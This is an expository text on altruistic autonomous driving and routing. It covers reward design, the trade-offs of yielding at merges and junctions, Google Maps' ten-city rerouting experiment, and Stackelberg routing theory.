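The same outflow can occur with short or long trips. If 20 cars leave the road each minute, there could be 15 cars on it making 45-second trips or 100 cars making five-minute trips. *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction* (Zhang, Macke and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by an overlapping team, therefore reports outflow and average speed together.

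Outflow also doesn't measure who gets through. In the ramp example, blocking lowers outflow from 22 cars a minute to 20. But if the main road alone could supply 22 cars a minute, the most that the road can carry, a vehicle could close the ramp permanently without lowering outflow. On a network with many exits, vehicles could raise outflow by favouring short trips over long ones. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) addresses part of this problem by adding fairness and safety to the reward. On a simulated network of 18 intersections, its method reduced average waits by 20–53% and the worst neglect of any traffic stream by 60–86% compared with other methods.

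Outflow also responds late to congestion. *Learning to Control and Coordinate Mixed Traffic Through Robot Vehicles* (2023) found that a reward based on outflow was slow to register a jam at an intersection, because cars that had already cleared the intersection were still leaving the network. A reward measured over a short period could therefore stay high while a jam was forming.

Total travel time avoids these problems only if it covers everyone's whole trip. If it covers only time on the main road, blocking the ramp seems to cut it from 220 minutes to 150, because fewer cars are there. Timing has to start when drivers want to set off, and the simulation has to run until the last one arrives. The set of drivers also has to stay fixed. Otherwise, the total would fall if the 20 drivers on the ramp gave up and went home, even though they would be no better off.

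Even a reward based on everyone's total travel time allows long delays for a few people if many others each save a little time. The system optimum allows this by definition, so a designer who also cares about fairness has to add a limit on individual delays.

A good measure for judging traffic may be a poor reward for training. Cui and colleagues could not use outflow as a reward for individual vehicles, because a vehicle affects outflow mainly after it has left the road, when it no longer receives rewards. They instead based each vehicle's reward on its own time, the average speed of all traffic and a bonus for leaving, and used outflow to judge the result. The best mixture gave average speed a weight of only 20% and reached an outflow of 1,797 cars an hour.

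In a more recent example, *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compares several rewards for a traffic-light controller that learns. The reward based directly on waiting time led to an average wait of 320 seconds and a queue of about 80 vehicles. A reward based on changes in waiting time cut the wait to 4.4 seconds and the queue to about 14.

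## Giving way at merges and junctions

Drivers affect each other's travel time by how they drive as well as by which route they take. When a car on a motorway slows down to let another in from a ramp, the merging car saves time, but the yielding car and the cars behind it lose some. If enough cars are behind, yielding increases total travel time.

### When letting a car in saves time

Let S be the time the merging car saves when another car yields. Let d₀ be the time the yielding car loses, and d₁ to dₙ the time that each of the n cars behind it loses. Yielding lowers total travel time if

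S > d₀ + d₁ + … + dₙ

Suppose the merging car saves 15 seconds, and slowing down costs the yielding car and every car behind it 4 seconds each (these numbers are invented):

| | Light traffic, nobody behind | Dense traffic, 20 cars behind |
|---|---|---|
| Merging car saves | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Yielding car loses | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Cars behind lose | 0 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Change in total travel time | −11 seconds | +69 seconds |

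With these numbers, yielding reduces total delay if at most two cars are behind. A marginal-cost altruist would not yield with three or more behind. With exactly three, a vehicle with an others-only objective would still yield, because it counts the 12 seconds lost by the cars behind but not its own 4. Total delay would then rise by one second.

If more cars are waiting on the ramp, they may also gain, and their savings count on the left side of the condition. The cars behind the yielding one may also lose less time than it does, because a driver with room to spare can let the gap ahead shrink and brake more gently than the car in front. If the losses are 4, 3, 2 and 1 seconds and then zero, they total only 10 seconds, and yielding saves time overall even with 20 cars behind. Toghi and colleagues similarly argue that traffic behind a slowing altruistic vehicle can contract and expand, so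 the slowdown reaches only a limited group.

### Delay out of sight

When a car slows to let another merge in dense traffic, the drivers behind have little room to spare. Each reacts a moment late and has to brake harder than the driver ahead, so the slowdown can grow as it moves back, and cars farther back may have to stop. This wave can reach drivers who arrive after the merging car has gone and whom the yielding car never detects. In *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, Wang, He and Li (2026) cite research showing that poor lane changes can set off such stop-and-go waves. They also cite capacity losses of 3–20% once congestion sets in at weaving ramps, where an entrance and an exit are close together and cars cross paths between them.

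Rules for considerate driving often cover only the nearest cars. Toghi and colleagues simulate human drivers with a standard lane-changing model, in which a driver weighs their own gain in acceleration against the effect on one car behind in each lane and ignores everyone further back. The reward for the autonomous vehicles in the same study covers more drivers, but it gives less weight to a human driver's speed the further away they are. If the weight were inversely proportional to distance, a driver 200 metres away would count a tenth as much as one 20 metres away.

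At junctions, yielding can also waste capacity. Cars in one stream can follow each other closely, but a car from a crossing stream needs a longer gap. *Cyclic Modulation Control of Multi-Conflict Connected Automated Traffic* (2026) gives the average gap as

α × crossing gap + (1 − α) × following gap

where α is the share of cars that cross right after one from another stream. The more often the streams alternate, the fewer cars get through.

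Suppose the following gap is 1.5 seconds and the crossing gap is 4 seconds. Twenty cars are about to cross on the main road, and one car is waiting in a side street. If nobody yields, the last of the twenty crosses after 28.5 seconds and the side-street car crosses after 32.5. If the first car on the main road yields, the side-street car crosses immediately and saves 32.5 seconds, but the twenty main-road cars each cross 4 seconds later and lose 80 seconds in total.

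If the crossing gap were also 1.5 seconds, the side-street driver would save 30 seconds and the twenty others would lose 30 seconds in total, so yielding would only change who waits. The whole net loss of 47.5 seconds therefore comes from the longer gap between cars from different streams. Letting waiting cars through in groups wastes less capacity than one at a time, although *Cyclic Modulation Control* also finds that larger groups increase the average wait.

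A system that can detect all the approaching cars can identify when yielding helps. *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* (2025) simulated such systems at intersections and roundabouts. In the most favourable setting, cooperation increased throughput by up to 30.1% and cut waiting time by a factor of five. The method that minimised total lost time made some extra vehicles yield. But where a road narrowed, reordering the cars could not raise throughput, because an unbroken flow in the priority lane was already optimal.

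### Altruistic vehicles at a simulated merge

Toghi and colleagues tested yielding in a simulation with four autonomous vehicles and 20 simulated human drivers. In each 18-second run, one car tries to join a highway from a ramp. At each step, an autonomous vehicle can speed up, slow down, change lanes in either direction or carry on as before.

An altruistic vehicle's reward depends on its own driving and other drivers' progress, but most of it comes from the bonus for a successful merge. The vehicles trained for 15,000 runs with deep Q-learning. They learned one at a time while the others' policies stayed fixed, which kept the traffic steadier for each learner. Each vehicle then shared its updated network with the rest.

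Most human drivers on the ramp failed to merge when the autonomous vehicles on the highway were selfish or took only one another into account. When the vehicles also took human drivers into account, most merges succeeded, and both autonomous and human-driven cars travelled further on average than with selfish vehicles.

One altruist was not enough:

| Autonomous vehicles with the altruistic reward | Runs with a failed merge | Runs with a crash | Average distance travelled |
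|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

The team designed the merge to require all the autonomous vehicles to cooperate, so the failure of a single altruistic vehicle there does not show that one would be useless on real roads.

*Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) measured how far a merging car got when the vehicles on the highway were selfish and when they were altruistic, with a social value orientation angle of 45° (equal weights). With selfish vehicles, the merging car usually crashed after about 220 metres or got stuck on the ramp. With altruistic vehicles, it travelled about 450 metres.

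These results support courtesy where the alternative is a crash. In the simulation with four autonomous vehicles, cars cannot stop on the highway or the ramp, so a car that fails to merge hits the barrier at the end. A real driver could often stop and lose 15 seconds. The runs are also too short to capture a queue that builds up over several minutes. The experiments therefore don't test the dense-traffic example, where saving one driver a little time delays many others. The simulated human drivers follow simple formulas, and real ones may react differently to a car that slows down to make room.

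### The best degree of altruism

In tests by Toghi and colleagues, the best angle was between purely selfish and purely altruistic. They scored each angle by averaging the percentage of runs with a crash and the percentage with a failed merge.

*Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) describes how an autonomous vehicle's driving changes with the weight it places on human drivers' interests. A strongly sympathetic vehicle slows down and holds back the traffic behind it until the merging car has a safe path. A weakly sympathetic one brakes at first, then speeds up and passes the merging car. Both let the car merge, but the strongly sympathetic vehicle covers less distance.

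Poor learning is a likelier explanation than delay for why full altruism did worse. *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles* suggests that too much altruism is self-defeating because it interferes with learning basic driving skills, and a purely altruistic vehicle gets no reward for its own driving performance. The score counts only crashes and failed merges, so holding up traffic could not by itself have lowered it. This also means that the best angle for safe merging may not be the one that minimises total travel time.

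### Making room by changing lanes

A driver can also make room for merging cars by moving to another lane. In *Employing Altruistic Vehicles at On-ramps to Improve the Social Traffic Conditions*, Li, Brown and Horowitz (2021) model a highway with two lanes and a ramp. Drivers in the outer lane can stay there and mix with traffic from the ramp, or move to the inner lane and avoid it. They consider ramps where too few selfish drivers move over.

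Let Φ be the share of outer-lane drivers who move over when everyone is selfish, and Δ the share that minimises total delay. Li and colleagues prove two results:

- Altruistic vehicles reduce total delay if and only if β is above zero and they make up more than Φ of outer-lane traffic.
- They bring it to the minimum if and only if β = 1 and they make up at least Δ.

The first condition follows from how selfish drivers respond. For the ramp in the paper's example, Φ is 54% and Δ is 60%. Suppose 30% of the drivers are altruists and they all move over. Selfish drivers then move over only until both choices take equally long, which happens when 54% of all drivers have moved. Selfish drivers make up 24 percentage points of that total, compared with all 54 when there are no altruists, and total delay is unchanged. Once altruists exceed 54%, no selfish drivers are moving over, so when another altruist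 moves over, no selfish driver can offset it by staying in lane instead.

The possible gain is small. With the example's coefficients, the optimum reduces total delay by only about 1%. Partial altruism achieves most of that. If there are enough altruists, the share of drivers who move over is

((1 − β)/(1 + β)) × Φ + (2β/(1 + β)) × Δ

At β = 0.5, this share is two thirds of the way from Φ to Δ. Total delay is a quadratic function of the share, so moving the remaining third would add only a ninth of the possible reduction in delay.

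A vehicle that overestimates the harm it does can move over when it should stay. For ramps like the one in the example, Li and colleagues find that the safest weight is β = 1/√(e₁ × e₂) when the vehicle's estimate is between e₁ and e₂ times the true harm. If estimates range from correct to four times the true harm, β should be 0.5.

At a weaving ramp, it can be more considerate to stay in the outer lane, because drivers who move to the inner lane get in the way of cars trying to leave the highway from it. Wang and colleagues study ramps where selfish drivers move over too often, so altruists help by staying put. In their main example, total delay does not fall until altruistic vehicles under central control make up about 60% of through traffic in the outer lane, and it reaches its minimum at about 70%. The altruists themselves fare worse as total delay falls.

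Wang and colleagues warn that their formulas suit free-flowing traffic and may miss the effects of queues. Li and colleagues use the same kind of formula, so neither study captures the waves of braking that cause delays when vehicles give way in dense traffic.

### Caution is not altruism

A car may hesitate because it cannot determine whether a gap is safe, which can look like courtesy even though the decision takes no account of other people's time. If nobody gains from the wait, S is zero and the hesitation raises total travel time whenever it delays anyone, so only safety can justify it.

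Human drivers may also exploit cautious cars. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) models a driver who wants to squeeze into a gap in the next lane. If the car behind the gap is human-driven, the driver assumes it will keep its speed, and gives up if the gap is too short. If the car is autonomous, the driver knows it will brake to restore a safe distance, and cuts in. The braking lowers road capacity and can start a traffic jam with no visible cause. In the model, the problem is worst when about 45% of vehicles are autonomous, because this kind of cut-in needs both a human driver and a cautious vehicle. But Song assumes that drivers can recognise autonomous vehicles and know they always yield.

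*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) finds that the effect of automated vehicles on traffic flow depends on their share of traffic, on speed, and on whether they are clustered or scattered among human drivers.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had trouble with hesitation for years. Robohub's *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* (2018) describes residents of Chandler, Arizona, annoyed by how long its vans hesitated at a left turn across traffic. By mid-2025, its cars in San Francisco were driving more assertively. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) gives the example of cars starting to roll before a pedestrian had fully crossed the road.

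Waymo confirmed that it had made the change on purpose. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told the Wall Street Journal that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" (*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025). He said that cars that are too passive become disruptive, and that the company needed the change to expand in busy San Francisco, according to an extract of the article in Human Progress. One passenger recalled being stuck behind a double-parked car for several minutes before the change.

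This is good evidence of why Waymo changed its cars, but it does not measure how much time other drivers saved. The change also had a downside for pedestrians. One told the newspaper that a Waymo had started accelerating as soon as he was past its front.

Caution can also make robotaxis block one another. When traffic signals in San Francisco lost power in December 2025, some Waymo cars asked for remote confirmation before crossing. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society warns that delays can spiral when cars send more of these requests than remote staff can handle. It also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. The gridlock resembles the kind that occurs when altruists block each other, but concern for other drivers did not cause it.

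### When courtesy is worth the lost seconds

The yielding condition assumes that a driver who isn't let in will wait. But a driver running out of ramp may force their way in, and everyone behind then has to brake anyway. Suppose a forced merge delays the car on the main road and the 20 behind it by 6 seconds each, while slowing down early to make room delays them by 4 seconds each. If the merging car arrives at the same time either way, making room saves a total of 42 seconds.

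Courtesy can also prevent crashes, which block lanes as well as injuring people. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that lane changing causes about 10% of crashes. To include this benefit, add the expected delay that yielding prevents to the left side of the condition:

S + (reduction in crash probability × delay a crash would cause) > d₀ + d₁ + … + dₙ

In the dense-traffic example, yielding raised total travel time by 69 seconds. Suppose a crash would delay 1,000 drivers by ten minutes each, or 600,000 seconds. Yielding would then save time on average if it lowered the chance of a crash by more than about 1 in 8,700, even without counting injuries. But braking suddenly for a merging car can also cause a rear-end crash, and the expected delay from that crash counts against yielding.

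## When other-regarding routing reduces delay

The best evidence that rerouting a few drivers can speed up traffic comes from an experiment on real roads, published in *Nature Cities* in June 2026. Google changed the directions that Google Maps gave in ten large US cities, steering some trips away from congested roads. Fewer than 2% of trips got different directions, and speeds on the congested roads rose by about 2%.

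The drivers were human and could ignore the directions. But the app weighed routes as an altruistic vehicle's software would, adding a penalty for crowded roads on top of their travel time.

### Google's experiment in ten cities

Google chose roughly 100 stretches of road in each city that had recurring bottlenecks or heavy rush-hour traffic. The routing software then added a penalty to any trip that used one of these stretches (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026, *The power of collaboration*). The trip switched to another route if one had a similar travel time and similar types of road. In Atlanta, this moved traffic from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the city.

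For six months, Google switched whole cities between the altered and the normal directions from day to day. Comparing drivers who got different directions on the same day would have understated the effect, because those with normal directions also benefit when others leave a busy road.

| Roads | Median change in speed |
|---|---|
| Targeted stretches | about +2% |
| All affected roads | about +0.35% |
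| All affected roads, morning and afternoon peaks | +0.5% |

The affected roads include those that received diverted traffic, so the experiment did more than move congestion elsewhere. Arora and Kreidieh estimated the changes with a statistical model that pools information across cities and hours. They report that the improvements are statistically significant, although the estimates for all affected roads are more spread out than those for the targeted stretches.

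The effect on speeds depended on the type of road. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) quotes an SFGate report that speeds rose by about 4.6% in the targeted areas of cities such as Los Angeles, where Google diverted traffic from highways.

The emissions savings were small. Fuel consumption rates on the targeted stretches fell by 0.5% to 1.0%, which Arora and Kreidieh estimate could save thousands of tons of CO₂ equivalent per city per year. SFGate gives a lower figure of about 1,000 metric tons a year, equal to the emissions of about 200 vehicles.

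### Did the drivers save time overall?

A detour can be faster per mile and still take longer, so higher speeds do not guarantee shorter trips. Arora and Kreidieh say that the rerouted drivers' alternatives had similar travel times, but not how much time those drivers lost. SFGate reports that travel times fell by 0.7%. Roepel (2026), in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route*, attributes this drop to cars in the highly congested areas.

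As a rough estimate, if 2% of drivers take a detour and the other 98% spend 0.35% less time on the road, total travel time falls as long as the detours add less than 17% to a trip, or 3.4 minutes to a 20-minute one. If the other drivers spend only a third of their time on affected roads, the limit is about 1.1 minutes. Routes with "similar" travel times could plausibly meet either limit, so total travel time in the experiment probably fell, but by a fraction of a percent.

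The gain might shrink if Google made the change permanent. When altruists leave a busy road for good, selfish drivers can learn that it has become quicker and take their place. Because Google kept switching the directions back, drivers who choose routes by habit had little chance to notice. (Drivers who follow live traffic reports could respond the same day, and the measured speeds include their response.)

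Faster roads can also attract new trips, an effect called induced demand. Alexandre Bayen, who co-wrote the study, told SFGate that his team "only operated at the margin" and that too much success would bring out more drivers and cancel the benefit.

### Drivers who did not volunteer

Smith (2026) raises an ethical objection in the title of *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, an article on the conservative news and opinion site RedState. The article's summary describes the new routes as slower. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the rerouted drivers or city authorities.

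In Google's defence, the app only recommended routes, the alternatives were supposed to take about as long, and people who don't use Google Maps benefited too. But drivers who assume the app is finding their best route cannot refuse a sacrifice they don't know about. The case for consent is stronger if detours are long or fall on the same people every day, so the missing figure for lost time matters to the ethical argument as well as the traffic one.

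### A fourfold improvement, half of it without altruism

Some simulations produce far larger gains than Google's experiment, partly because they start from worse traffic. *Altruistic Autonomy* reports that average delay fell by a factor of four. It defines a rider's altruism as the longest travel time they will accept, expressed as a multiple of the quickest trip's time.

In its model, travel time on a free-flowing road stays constant up to a maximum number of cars per minute, whereas with ordinary delay functions it rises smoothly with traffic. If more cars crowd on, the road jams and fewer get through. The same number of cars per minute can therefore travel a road quickly or in a jam, so there can be many user equilibria, some much slower than others. Autonomous vehicles follow each other more closely than human drivers do, which raises a road's maximum flow.

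Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the benefit of altruism with a drive across Los Angeles. When traffic is light, the trip takes 25 minutes by Coldwater Canyon and 30 minutes by the 405 freeway. If Coldwater can't carry everybody, selfish drivers queue there until it also takes 30 minutes. Suppose riders in autonomous cars accept trips up to 20% longer than the quickest one in exchange for a cheaper ride. A planner can then send enough of them along the 405 to clear the queue on Coldwater. Their trips still take 30 minutes, while trips on Coldwater drop to 25.

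Autonomous vehicles can reduce delay even if they accept only slightly longer trips. In an invented example, three roads take 20, 21 and 60 minutes when clear. Road 1 has just enough room for the human drivers, and road 2 has just enough for an equal number of autonomous vehicles. If the autonomous vehicles accept trips 5% longer than the quickest, they can stay on road 2, and the average trip takes 20.5 minutes. If they are selfish, some move to road 1 and jam it. It then carries fewer cars, the rest overflow onto road 3, and at equilibrium every trip takes 60 minutes. The gain from altruism grows without limit as the third road gets slower.

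Bıyık and colleagues also simulated individual cars on two sets of parallel roads. The table gives the average trip in seconds, calculated from the total delay and the number of cars per second:

| Traffic pattern | Two roads | Four roads |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed selfish equilibrium | 495 | 374 |
| Best selfish equilibrium | 226 | 125 |
| Best pattern with altruists | 114 | 104 |

On two roads, the average trip time falls from 495 to 114 seconds, a fourfold improvement. More than half of that factor comes from replacing a jammed selfish equilibrium with a better one that is still selfish. Altruism then halves the average again, but only if riders will accept trips 2.5 times as long as the quickest.

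On four roads, when three quarters of the cars are autonomous and their riders accept trips up to 50% longer than the quickest, altruism reduces average delay by just 16% from the best selfish equilibrium. If the riders accept trips only up to 25% longer, the reduction is still 14%.

The fair baseline depends on a city's existing traffic. A planner who clears jammed roads deserves credit for the whole improvement, but if drivers are already near the best selfish equilibrium, only the improvement beyond that equilibrium is available. Bıyık and colleagues calculate the good traffic patterns but do not show how to move from one to another.

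### Learning to steer a fleet

In *Learning How to Dynamically Route Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads*, Lazar, Bıyık and colleagues (2019) used deep reinforcement learning to train a central planner that chooses routes for all the autonomous cars. In their model, human drivers choose their own routes selfishly and take time to react to new conditions. Everybody has the same starting point and destination, and accidents close lanes at random.

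The planner controls only its own cars, but their routes change the travel time on each road, which changes the roads human drivers choose. On parallel roads, the trained planner brought traffic to the best possible equilibrium, both from a jammed start and after an accident. Two other methods, including a greedy optimiser, failed to reach it.

Because the planner decides for the whole fleet, it avoids the credit assignment problem that the altruistic vehicles in Csömör faced, without needing difference rewards. But this requires a central system that tracks the state of traffic and can give every autonomous car its route.

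### How much altruism does a city need?

Central control may not be necessary if vehicles can coordinate among themselves. Davis, Jennings and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Optimization of Vehicle Route Planning*, simulated morning traffic in Annapolis, Boulder, Duluth and Manhattan to find out how altruistic such vehicles would have to be. Each car could take the shortest route, the one with the highest speed limits, or a compromise between the two. The cars passed information about their plans to one another through a branching network, and each chose the route with the lowest value of

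(1 − w) × unevenness of traffic across streets + w × the car's own dislike of the route

A car with w = 1 is completely selfish, and one with w = 0 is completely altruistic. The dislike of a route depends on how slow it was in earlier simulations. Davis and colleagues tested 11 values of w, with five runs of each in every city.

The researchers had expected partial altruism to help, but trips became significantly shorter only with complete altruism, and only in Manhattan and Duluth. In Boulder and Annapolis, travel times followed no clear pattern. No moderate level of altruism therefore produced most of the gain. Traffic spread more evenly in all four cities as altruism increased, another case of a traffic measure improving without shorter trips.

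The all-or-nothing result may be an artefact of the formula. Davis and colleagues note that its two terms differ in numerical size, so the balance between them shifts only when w is close to zero. A car with w = 0.1 is nominally 90% altruistic but may behave almost selfishly, much like the "social" vehicles in Csömör.

The amount of traffic better explains why some cities gained and others did not. Davis and colleagues tested this in the smaller town of Eichstätt, with 100 to 1,500 cars. Completely altruistic cars consistently had shorter trips than selfish ones, typically by 20 to 40 seconds, once there were more than about 400 to 500 cars on the roads.

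This test also avoids a weakness of the city comparison, which counted only each car's first completed trip in a 30-minute run and so left out cars still stuck on their first trip at the end. The Eichstätt runs were long enough for almost every car to finish its first trip.

Çolak, Lima and González (2016) found more encouraging results for partial altruism in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*. They used mobile phone records to model the morning peak in five cities and tested a central routing scheme that gave varying weight to the social good. Moderate weights were enough to save a significant amount of time. The two studies measure altruism on different scales and assign routes differently, so a "moderate" weight in this study does not correspond to a value of w in the other.

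### When a detour pays

The Bureau of Public Roads formula explains why altruism needs congestion to be useful. Suppose a busy road takes 10 minutes when empty, and one car leaves it for an uncrowded route that takes 2 minutes longer than the busy road does at the time. If no other car takes its place, the effect on total travel time is:

| Traffic on the busy road, relative to capacity | Trip on the busy road (minutes) | Delay one car causes others (minutes) | Change in total travel time (minutes) |
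|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.1 | 0.4 | +1.6 |
| 100% | 11.5 | 6.0 | −4.0 |
| 150% | 17.6 | 30.4 | −28.4 |

The detour wastes time when the road is half empty, but when the road is overloaded, it saves the other drivers 15 times as much time as the diverted car loses. This is why rerouting under 2% of trips could have a measurable effect. Michael Manville, an urban planning professor at UCLA who was not involved in Google's study, told SFGate that when a road is on the verge of a long delay, moving a few vehicles produces a "not gigantic but noticeable result".

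The successful cases share more than heavy traffic. Google diverted trips only to routes with similar travel times, and Bıyık and colleagues' altruists refuse any route that takes longer than a fixed multiple of the quickest travel time. These limits prevent the extreme sacrifices of the others-only fleet, which sent all 800 of its cars into a jam. The alternative routes also have room for extra cars. In each case, the decision about which vehicles should move uses information about more than one vehicle's surroundings, such as Google's traffic history or the plans that cars exchange in Davis and colleagues' simulations.

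Altruistic routing can also look better because drivers' ordinary route choices are poor. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* describes a modelling study of Rio de Janeiro during the 2016 Olympics, in which drivers who kept to their usual routes took up to 7% longer than under either "selfish" or "altruistic" routing. Most of the time saved came from better information, and the extra benefit of altruism was unclear.

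Navigation apps can create some of the congestion that altruistic routing then relieves. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using route recommendations from leading providers. As more drivers followed the recommendations, traffic converged on fewer roads. Routes were up to 14% less varied when everyone followed them than when no one did. The apps reduced CO₂ emissions when few people used them, but this benefit shrank as use grew and in some cases reversed. Google compared its altered directions with its normal ones, so part of the improvement may have come from undoing this concentration.

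### Planning for the selfish response

A planner can avoid some of the harm that altruistic vehicles cause by predicting where selfish drivers will go. Game theorists call this Stackelberg routing. The planner assigns routes to the cars it controls, and the other drivers then settle into an equilibrium around them. The planner chooses the assignment that gives the lowest total travel time once the other drivers have settled.

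A marginal-cost altruist instead asks how much time its move would save if nobody else moved. The two approaches often agree. On Pigou's roads, suppose that 10% of the cars are altruistic or belong to a planner. Either way, they take the slow road, and the selfish drivers stay on the quick one. Total travel time is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91

which is 9% less than when everyone is selfish.

The approaches disagree on Hill and Brown's three roads, where altruists move from road 2 to road 1, human drivers fill the gap, and total travel time rises from 2 to 3. A planner would foresee this. If it moved a share s of the fleet to road 1, where the trip takes 2 hours, everyone else's trip would soon take an hour again, and total travel time would be

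2s + (1 − s) + 1 = 2 + s

The best choice is s = 0, so the planner leaves the fleet where it is.

A planner can always give its cars the routes they would take if they were selfish, and the other drivers then have no reason to change theirs. So a planner with an accurate forecast never has to do worse than selfish traffic. Marginal-cost altruists can't fall back on selfish routes in this way. A theorem guarantees that they do no harm, but only on certain networks.

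Google's experiment falls between the two approaches. The software added a penalty to individual roads, as an altruistic rule does, but Google chose those roads using data on the whole city. Google also measured how traffic responded instead of relying on a forecast, and could have removed the penalties if speeds had fallen.

### Limits of central steering

Even a planner with a perfect forecast may achieve little if it controls few cars. In *Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies* (2004), Roughgarden studied parallel roads and a simple rule: calculate the system optimum, then use the controlled cars to fill its slowest roads first. If the planner controls a share a of the traffic, total travel time is at most 1/a times the optimum, whatever the delay functions. With linear delays, the limit is

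4 / (3 + a)

which is 1.29 when the planner controls 10% of the cars and 1.14 when it controls half, compared with 1.33 when it controls none. Roughgarden also proved that finding the best possible assignment is NP-hard, so a planner for a large network may have to settle for a good one.

No such guarantee holds for every network. Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer proved in *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (2010) that, however large a share of traffic a planner controls, short of all of it, no strategy can keep total travel time within a fixed multiple of the optimum on every network, even if each network has a single start and destination. Higher multiples require larger networks, and the proof uses specially chosen delay functions, so the result does not mean that steering fails in ordinary cities.

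*Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) restores a guarantee by restricting delays to linear functions. It proves that a planner can then lower the price of anarchy on a network of any shape. Its method extends SCALE, an earlier strategy in which the planner divides its cars among routes in the same proportions as the system optimum. As the share of autonomous cars approaches zero, the guarantee weakens to the one for human traffic alone. The proof does not apply to real roads near capacity, where delays rise much more steeply than linear functions and routing the autonomous cars can help most.
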